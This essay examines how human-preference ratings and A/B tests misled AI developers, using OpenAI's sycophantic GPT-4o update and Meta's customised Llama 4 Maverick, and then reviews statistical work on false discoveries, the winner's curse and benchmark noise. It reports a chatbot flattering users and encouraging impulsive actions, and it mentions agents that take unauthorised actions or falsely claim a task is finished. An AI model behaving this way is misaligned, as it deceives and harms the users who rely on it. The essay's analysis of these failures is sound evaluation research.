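There are also good reasons to expect people to prefer a flattering chatbot. When OpenAI's teams reviewed the update, they concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In a 2023 Anthropic study described in Georgetown Law's brief, reward models often gave higher scores to well-written answers that confirmed a user's misconception than to more accurate ones. HH's popularity is what one would expect from such a bias. Testing HH with ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much they liked it, but would not have removed the bias.

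Most users might even have chosen to keep HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe those who complained as ChatGPT's most vocal users, and nobody has published what the others thought.

 

The update's popularity doesn't show that it was an improvement. Praise for a business idea is useful only if the chatbot would have criticised a bad one. People in an A/B test see only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether the chatbot praises everyone. After the launch, people compared answers online and the pattern became obvious, which may be why a fault the A/B test missed came to light within two days. Many people who had enjoyed the praise would probably have valued it less once they knew. OpenAI also reports that the update validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, all of which can harm even someone who enjoys the conversation.

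OpenAI lacked a measure of sycophancy itself. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Under OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, models should not be sycophantic, and the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester could therefore ask each question twice, once as someone who believes the right answer and once as someone who believes a wrong one, and count how often the chatbot changes its answer. A second test could present plainly bad plans and count how many the chatbot praises. A few hundred prompts of each kind would measure sycophancy, which half a million ordinary users had no way to report.

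A longer test might have helped, but only if people tire of flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Yet HH had already made people more likely to return each day. If flattery keeps people coming back, a measure based on return visits favors flattery just as the thumbs-up button does.

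### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have blocked its release.

Testers also have their own tastes, so the rule may block updates that would have served users well. A sensible compromise would be to delay the launch when a tester has doubts and build a test for the suspected fault.

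OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its other evaluations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It said it would explain the known limitations of even small updates. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for an independent party to verify them.

Later events give some evidence that the fixes worked and some that the pressure behind the mistake remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and a team of Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and circulated a memo whose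 goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by year's end.

### The Llama 4 Maverick that people could not download

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two downloadable models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. To promote Maverick, Meta cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but it was different from the one people could download.

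The Decoder (2025) reported that users soon noticed Maverick behaving differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended settings. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head comparisons, in which its answers were typically long, heavily formatted and full of emojis. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

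Thirty places may sound like a bigger difference than it was, because many models on the leaderboard had similar scores. Still, noise is a poor explanation for the gap. If the experimental version's score came from about 2,000 votes, its standard error was about 8 points. Even if Meta's 27 private variants were all equally good and it picked the highest-scoring one, luck would have added only about 15 points. The experimental version also had a distinctive style, which readers could see in the published contests.

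The experimental version may well have deserved its rank as a chatbot for Arena's voters. Correcting for length and formatting moved it only from second to fifth, although *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) found that it also lost ground under a correction that included emojis and tone. The serious error was using its score to promote another model. A company that chose Maverick because of the 1417 score would have installed a model that the same voters liked much less, and collecting more votes on the experimental version would never have revealed the problem.

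LMArena blamed Meta, saying in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the company "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model. LMArena also promised to change its own policies to prevent a repeat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the existing rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers could not tell from the name that the downloadable model might perform differently.

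### What Meta has acknowledged and what others infer

Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it was trying out many versions and had optimised this one for chat, according to heise online. In the interview *Mark Zuckerberg* at the end of April, the podcaster Patel brought up the downloadable model's rank, which was 35th by then. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that tuning a version of Maverick to rank near the top had been "relatively easy", and that the released version had no such tuning.

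These statements show that Meta knew the two versions differed and that tuning could raise a model's rank. They do not show why Meta made the experimental version, or whether it picked that version from its private variants because of the score. Meta probably wanted a high rank for its launch, since it put the score in its announcement. It may also have wanted a more conversational model for its own apps, which would explain why the version existed but not why Meta used its score to promote a different model.

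A separate rumour held that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions that benchmarks use to grade models. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called this "simply not true". The denial is irrelevant to the Arena score of 1417, because Arena's voters write their own prompts and there are no correct answers to memorise. Al-Dahle attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to technical problems at the services running the models, which he expected to take several days to fix. Such problems could have hurt the downloadable version's early results, but they less convincingly explain its 35th place more than three weeks after the release.

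Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and his departure followed disagreements about the company's direction. His remark is therefore better evidence of what senior people at Meta believed than of what the Llama team did.

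Fortune (2026) also reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores on particular benchmarks. The evidence is by far the strongest for LMArena, where Meta's announcement, LMArena's statement and Zuckerberg's interview all agree. There is less public evidence about which other scores came from special versions.

### Usage as a substitute for votes

Zuckerberg told Patel that optimising too much for leaderboards such as Arena had "led us astray". He said it had not produced the best product, the most use or the best feedback in Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta therefore preferred to judge its models by what users of its own products said they wanted and how they behaved. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to play down a leaderboard on which his model ranked 35th, and he gave no figures. But he was describing a disagreement between leaderboard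 results and product data that only Meta could observe.

OpenAI had relied on evidence similar to what Zuckerberg recommended. HH did well on feedback and return visits from real users, but OpenAI withdrew it days after launch. Usage data avoids one weakness of Arena, whose visitors may want different things than a company's customers do. But it does not show whether people return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them.

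OpenAI already had reason to be cautious about heavy use. In its month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this does not prove that heavy use harmed them, but it does mean that more use was not a reliable sign that ChatGPT was helping people.

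Measures of behaviour can also be flawed for reasons unrelated to users' tastes. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a computer's command line. It ranks them partly on signals such as file downloads, retries and users' expressions of disapproval. One signal, "steerability", originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixed nine would score 90 percent, while a model that made one mistake and failed to fix it would score zero. More sessions would not have corrected this flaw in the calculation, which Arena changed in September to count every turn it could judge, so that models also get credit for being right the first time.

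In October Arena added an index of specific failures in agents' work, including unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI took a similar approach to sycophancy, measuring a known fault directly instead of relying on users' overall reactions to reveal it.

### How far two cases can be generalised

The two releases show that experienced companies with plenty of data can be misled by human preference scores or mislead others with them. They also show how this happened in enough detail for other companies to look for the same weaknesses, but not how often it happens. Even the failure rate among OpenAI's five major updates in a year is unclear. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates suggests that at least one besides the known failure had a similar fault, and nobody has published a comparable review of the rest.

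The public also hears about failures more often than about successes. A company has little reason to write a long explanation of an update that worked, and reporters have little reason to interview 40 people about it. Even among failures, the public hears mainly about those that users can see. Anyone could recognise absurd flattery in a screenshot, but a chatbot that became slightly less accurate about tax law might cause no outcry.

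This selection also affects which causes seem important. Both cases involved large differences that many people noticed. Noise mostly causes mistakes when versions are nearly equal, so users are unlikely to notice or complain. The lack of a famous launch that failed because of an unlucky sample is therefore weak evidence that noise rarely leads teams to the wrong choice.

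## Error rates where decisions were checked afterwards

An outsider could work out how often rankings mislead AI teams only with a developer's full record of ordinary decisions and how the rejected options would have turned out. AI developers do not publish such records, and most could not compile one, because they usually release the winner of a comparison and stop work on the loser without learning how it would have done.

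Researchers have measured error rates for some related decisions, such as choosing between two versions of a web page or between two sets of training data. For web pages, they count the winning changes that did nothing, while for training data they count the choices that picked the worse option. Averaging the two kinds of rate makes no sense, because a website could launch many useless changes but hardly any harmful ones.

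### Winning changes that do nothing

The false discovery rate is the share of statistically significant results with no real effect behind them. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, estimated it from 4,964 effects in 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform for testing websites. Their three methods put the rate between 18 and 25 percent at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and between 28 and 37 percent at a looser 10 percent threshold. They advise managers to expect that about one in five changes that pass the 5 percent threshold will have no effect when launched.

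These figures are statistical estimates, not the results of running each test again. Such estimates usually rely on p-values, where a p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the change did nothing. Useless changes give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while changes with a real effect give mostly small ones. Half of the useless changes should therefore have p-values between 0.5 and 1, so if 35 percent of all p-values fall in that range, about 70 percent of the changes probably do nothing. Berman and Van den Bulte found that about 70 percent of the effects were truly zero, and they attribute most of the false discoveries to this.

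A false discovery of this kind leaves users no worse off, and the company loses only the cost of building and maintaining a useless change. A harmful change is much less likely to show a statistically significant gain, as long as the test has reasonable power.

The greater harm of a false discovery may be that the team stops looking for something better. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) estimates that, if the team does stop, it forgoes an improvement of 1.95 percent, which is larger than about three-quarters of the improvements in the paper's data. The paper also reports that about 73 percent of experimenters stopped a test just when a gain reached 90 percent confidence. Among the experiments affected, this raised the false discovery rate from 33 to 40 percent. An AI team makes the same mistake if it checks its votes every morning and stops once the new version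 is significantly ahead. Microsoft's translation researchers avoided it by planning their interim checks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each one.

### How the rate depends on the ideas

The same test can be trustworthy at one company and misleading at another, because the false discovery rate depends on how many of the ideas work. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculate it, under the name "false positive risk", as

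false discovery rate = U × 0.025 / (U × 0.025 + G × power)

where U is the share of ideas that are useless and G is the share that work. The formula uses 2.5 percent instead of 5 because half of the false alarms look like losses, which the company would not launch.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. With 80 percent power, its tests detect 80 of the good ones. Of the 900 useless ideas, about 22 also show a significant gain by chance. The company then has about 102 winners, and 22 percent of them do nothing. If its tests had only 20 percent power, it would find 20 good ideas and still about 22 useless ones, so more than half of its winners would do nothing.

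Kohavi and colleagues applied the formula to success rates that companies or their staff had reported:

| | Airbnb search | Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | Bing | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that work | 8% | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| False discoveries at 80% power | 26% | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| False discoveries at 50% power | 37% | 31% | 22% | 9% |
| False discoveries at 20% power | 59% | 53% | 41% | 20% |

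The researchers call the success rates ballpark estimates, since nobody knows the true rates and companies count successes in different ways. The definition of success matters most when power is low. If 10 percent of tests win, false discoveries can't make up more than a quarter of the wins, because useless ideas win only 2.5 percent of the time. The 53 percent false discovery rate in the table applies to a company where 10 percent of ideas truly work but only about 4 percent of tests win.

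The website GuessTheTest reported that a new page design had raised conversions (visitors who did what the site wanted) by 337 percent. The old page had converted 3 of 82 visitors and the new one 12 of 75, with a p-value of 0.009. Kohavi and colleagues had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at four large companies and had never seen an improvement close to that size. They calculated that reliably detecting a 10 percent improvement would take about 41,600 visitors per page, and that a test with about 80 per page would have about a 3 percent chance of detecting it (its power). Even if a third of all ideas worked, a significant result from such a test would be false 63 percent of the time. GuessTheTest later added a note saying that the test was too small and suggesting that it be repeated.

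Companies can lower their false discovery rate without finding better ideas. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team used a p-value threshold of 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. With the same number of users per test, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut the team's false discovery rate from 26 to about 9 percent, but it would also reduce the share of good ideas detected from 80 to 59 percent. Repeating the borderline tests recovers some of the missed ideas. An AI team could likewise set a stricter threshold for human ratings and collect extra votes on borderline candidates.

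The formula also applies to rater studies, but its inputs may be very different from those for website tests. A typical A/B test has thousands of users who act independently, while a rater study may have a few dozen people whose votes reflect their own tastes. Rater studies also often have very low power when the versions are similar. But few changes to a chatbot have an effect of exactly zero, so the formula's division of ideas into useless and working ones fits chatbots less well.

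The largest difference is that an online shop counting purchases measures something it wants, while a rater's preference is only a stand-in for quality. By the standard used here, OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update was probably a true discovery, because users did seem to prefer it. The false discovery rate therefore doesn't count mistakes that come from bias.

### The total effect of launched features at Airbnb

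Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied how to estimate the bias in a company's estimate of its total gain from the features it launches. Airbnb, where they worked, launched features whose tests showed significant success. Because of the winner's curse, the sum of those features' measured gains tended to exceed the true total.

The size of the error follows from the launch rule. If a company launches a change only when its measured effect passes a threshold, then each test it runs adds on average

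overstatement = standard error × φ((threshold − true effect) / standard error)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The average includes tests that lead to no launch and so add nothing.

Suppose a company runs 100 tests a year, each with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points of sales. Ninety of the changes do nothing, and ten raise sales by 1.4 percent each, which gives the tests 80 percent power. The launched changes truly add about 11.2 percent to sales, but their measured gains total 15.2 percent. If the ten good changes raised sales by only 0.56 percent each, the true total would be 1.1 percent and the measured total 5.1 percent. The overstatement is about 4 points in both cases, which is a moderate error relative to a true gain of 11.2 percent but a severe one relative to 1.1 percent.

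*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias would remain even with infinitely many experiments if each one stayed small, because every new test adds its own overstatement. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe the same bias when a company tests several versions at once and deploys the best performer, which is closer to how an AI team picks one candidate from a handful.

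*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, shows that the bias can also lead companies to misallocate resources when they divide them among product groups according to measured gains, because those gains can overstate the groups' impact. In the formula, the overstatement grows with the standard error, so a group that runs many small tests of weak ideas can appear to achieve more than one that runs a few precise tests. To correct for this, the paper recommends a Bayesian estimate, which is a form of shrinkage. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends another form of shrinkage, a model that estimates all the effects together.

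This problem carries over almost unchanged to AI teams that add up the measured gains of the changes they keep.

### Choosing training data with small models

Developers can't afford to train a full-sized language model on every dataset they are considering, so they often train small models and choose the dataset that produces the best one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) checked how often this works by training the larger models too. Previous researchers had typically trained one large model on the chosen data, so they could show that it did well but not whether the rejected data would have done better.

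The researchers prepared 25 datasets, including existing collections of web text and filtered or mixed versions. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each combination three times from different random starting points, producing 1,050 models in all. The work took about 820,000 hours on specialised chips, which helps explain why companies rarely check such decisions.

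The measure was decision accuracy, the share of choices between two options in which the evaluation picks the truly better one:

decision accuracy = pairs in which the small models pick the right dataset / all pairs of datasets

Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two datasets about 80 percent of the time. The better dataset was the one that gave the higher average score at 1 billion parameters, across the three runs and ten multiple-choice tests. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong. Training a small model takes only about 2 percent of the computing needed for a large one.

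Some of the errors came from noise. Even at the largest size, results from repeated runs on the same data had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most of the tests, so the right answer was somewhat uncertain for closely matched datasets. Repeating the runs would not remove other errors, because one dataset can be better for small models and another for large ones. Such a crossover can't be predicted from a ranking of small models. Magnusson and colleagues saw many crossovers but found it hard to tell the real ones from noise. They also tried eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes and could in principle predict crossovers, but none did better than ranking at a single size with the same amount of computing.

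An 80 percent success rate is better than it may sound. On the assumptions of the earlier hill-climbing calculation, a team that errs in 20 percent of its choices still gets

share of the possible gain = cos(π × 0.2)

or about 81 percent of what it would gain by always choosing correctly, because most of its mistakes are between nearly equal options. Crossovers could make the true share lower, since they don't depend on two options being close.

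These scores came from automatic tests with known correct answers, not from human ratings. But the experiment has the same structure as a rater study before a launch, in which a team uses a cheap measurement to predict the result of an expensive one. A similar crossover can happen there. A chatbot that impresses a rater in one short conversation may disappoint someone who uses it every day, and more ratings of short conversations won't reveal this.

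The figure of 80 does not apply directly to a chatbot team's comparisons. The 25 datasets included very different collections of text, while a chatbot team often compares versions that differ in one detail. The models were also tiny by the standards of 2026. Even within the experiment, accuracy depended heavily on the test. Small models were good at predicting which data would give the best results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but did little better than chance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

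### Why some tests lead to better decisions

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the *DataDecide* models to investigate these differences between tests. They defined

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's score near the end of training / average score

The signal is the range of scores among models trained on different data. The noise is the slight fluctuation in a single model's score as training continues. In one case, a 1-billion-parameter model's score varied within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 saved versions. If the models' scores on a test range from 40 to 50 and a typical model fluctuates by half a point, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 / 0.5, or 20.

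The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, enough to account for about 63 percent of the variation between tests. Neither signal nor noise alone had much relation to accuracy. This fits the theory of hill-climbing, in which the share of harmful changes depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of true effects. It also means that narrow confidence intervals don't guarantee good decisions, because a precise evaluation can still be useless for choosing between systems whose scores are almost identical.

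The researchers then tried to improve the ratio. Averaging each model's score over its last few saved versions raised decision accuracy on the 30-test average from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. A larger improvement came from changing the score itself. Instead of checking whether a model got each answer right, they measured how probable the model considered the correct answer, in "bits per byte". This gives partial credit to a model that nearly got the answer. Here is how often models with 150 million parameters picked the better data for models with 1 billion:

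| Test | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics problems) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average of all 30 tests | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The mathematics result needs caution. Magnusson and colleagues had found that a similar change helped small models predict which data would give large models the most correct programming answers. In mathematics, it helped only when they also judged the large models by the new measure, and they left open whether judging them that way is justified. A team that changes both the prediction and the target may accurately predict something it does not care about.

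Heineman and colleagues also improved decisions by discarding questions. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, using only the 16 subjects (out of 57) with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. They suspected that some noisy subjects had bad questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5 percent of the questions contained errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This overlap is suggestive but weak evidence, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7.

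A team that uses human raters could calculate a similar ratio for each type of prompt by comparing the spread between systems with the variation between repeated ratings. But discarding the noisy prompts would be riskier than discarding faulty exam questions. Raters may disagree about poems because tastes differ. A team that dropped poetry would get a more stable ranking, but the ranking would no longer cover part of what its users want. *Signal and Noise* measures only noise from the training process, so its results do not show how much noise raters or prompts would add.

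### Searches that keep whatever scores higher

The closest measured equivalent to hill-climbing is tuning the settings of machine learning programs. A search program tries one combination of settings after another, scores each on a limited set of data, and keeps the one with the best score so far. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed searches from seven earlier projects that had also scored every combination on separate test data. Those test scores show whether a search replaced a good combination with a worse one that got a lucky score.

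Their measure is

relative overtuning = (best true score among the winners so far − true score of the final winner) / (best true score among the winners so far − true score at the start)

Suppose a team starts a search with settings that are 80 percent accurate on the test data, later switches to settings that are 84 percent accurate, and finishes with settings that are 83 percent accurate. It has lost one of the four points it gained, so the search's relative overtuning is 0.25. If the team finishes at 79 percent instead, the relative overtuning is 1.25, and the team would have done better to keep the settings it started with.

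| Outcome of the search | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| No loss | about 60% |
| Lost up to a tenth of the gain | about 10% |
| Lost more than a tenth, but not all | about 20% |
| Ended worse than it started | about 10% |

So most searches did well despite the noise, as the theory predicts when improvements are reasonably common. But the table leaves out about 38 percent of all searches, in which no winner beat the starting settings by at least 0.001 on the test data. The researchers excluded these because the formula divides by the improvement, which was zero or close to it. Some of the excluded searches started with the best settings they ever adopted, so any replacement made things worse. The share of all searches that ended worse than they started could therefore be higher or lower than 10 percent.

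The results also varied widely between projects. One had almost no overtuning. In two others, overtuning affected more than half of the searches, and more than 15 percent of searches ended worse than they started. An AI team could not tell in advance which project its own work would resemble.

The searches decided which changes to keep by the same rule as hill-climbing with human ratings, but they generated proposals differently. Most tried settings at random or from a fixed list, whereas engineers adjust the current version and discard ideas that look bad. Engineers' proposals are therefore probably better on average, though each one also keeps any fault in the version it builds on. The searches also reused the same data throughout. A team can avoid this by recruiting new raters and writing new prompts for each comparison, but comparisons between rounds are then noisier.

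### Reused test sets in competitions and image recognition

In the 2010s, many machine learning researchers worried that their field's progress was partly an illusion, because thousands of papers reported improvements on the same few test sets and competitors could submit repeatedly to the same leaderboard. Blum and Hardt had proved that a competitor could climb such a leaderboard by submitting random guesses. Two large studies in 2019 checked whether ordinary researchers had accidentally overfitted to their test sets, and found much less overfitting than many had feared. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), researchers recall being "deeply surprised" by this.

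*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle randomly divides the test questions into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. If competitors had adapted to the public questions, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

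The two scores generally matched closely. The best tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was usually less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. In one contest with 24,532 submissions and about 60,000 public test questions, the public scores of the top submissions were about a point too high. Blum and Hardt's attack used fewer submissions relative to the number of questions but gained 11 points, because the attacker was trying to exploit the leaderboard, while most competitors were trying to solve the problem.

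Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy were exceptions, with unusually large gaps between public and private scores. Most of these had very small test sets, in one case with only 90 public questions, and one had split its data non-randomly. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 questions as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, but rater studies often use a few hundred prompts. In Hu and Tang's more recent experiments with language models, reusing 16 questions inflated the final scores far more than reusing 256.

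Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for two famous image recognition benchmarks, which researchers had been using for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as possible, down to the source of the photographs and the instructions for the people who labelled them. Accuracy on ImageNet, the larger benchmark, fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed:

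| Model | Original accuracy | Original rank | New accuracy | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 1 | 72.2% | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 4 | 72.2% | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 21 | 67.0% | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 43 | 61.9% | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 64 | 44.0% | 64 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the smaller benchmark, each extra point corresponded to 1.7 points. If later models had merely adapted to the old photographs, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that a decade of choosing models by their test scores had produced real progress.

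Some of the repeated human evaluations also produced lower scores in almost the same order. But nearly tied models changed places even with 10,000 photographs. On ImageNet, the original leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, although the two models' new scores were identical to one decimal place. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes of rank in the Kaggle contests, because noise can reorder many similar entries without any overfitting. Their result suggests that scores on reused tests can stay accurate to within about a point, but a launch decision may depend on a smaller difference.

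Both studies also scored models against answer keys, so models could raise their scores only by recognising more images or by adapting to the particular test set. When humans vote on answers, models can also gain by exploiting a taste that raters share, such as a preference for confident or long answers. New raters and prompts would then confirm the improvement, much as new photographs confirmed progress on ImageNet, even if the models' answers had become less accurate.
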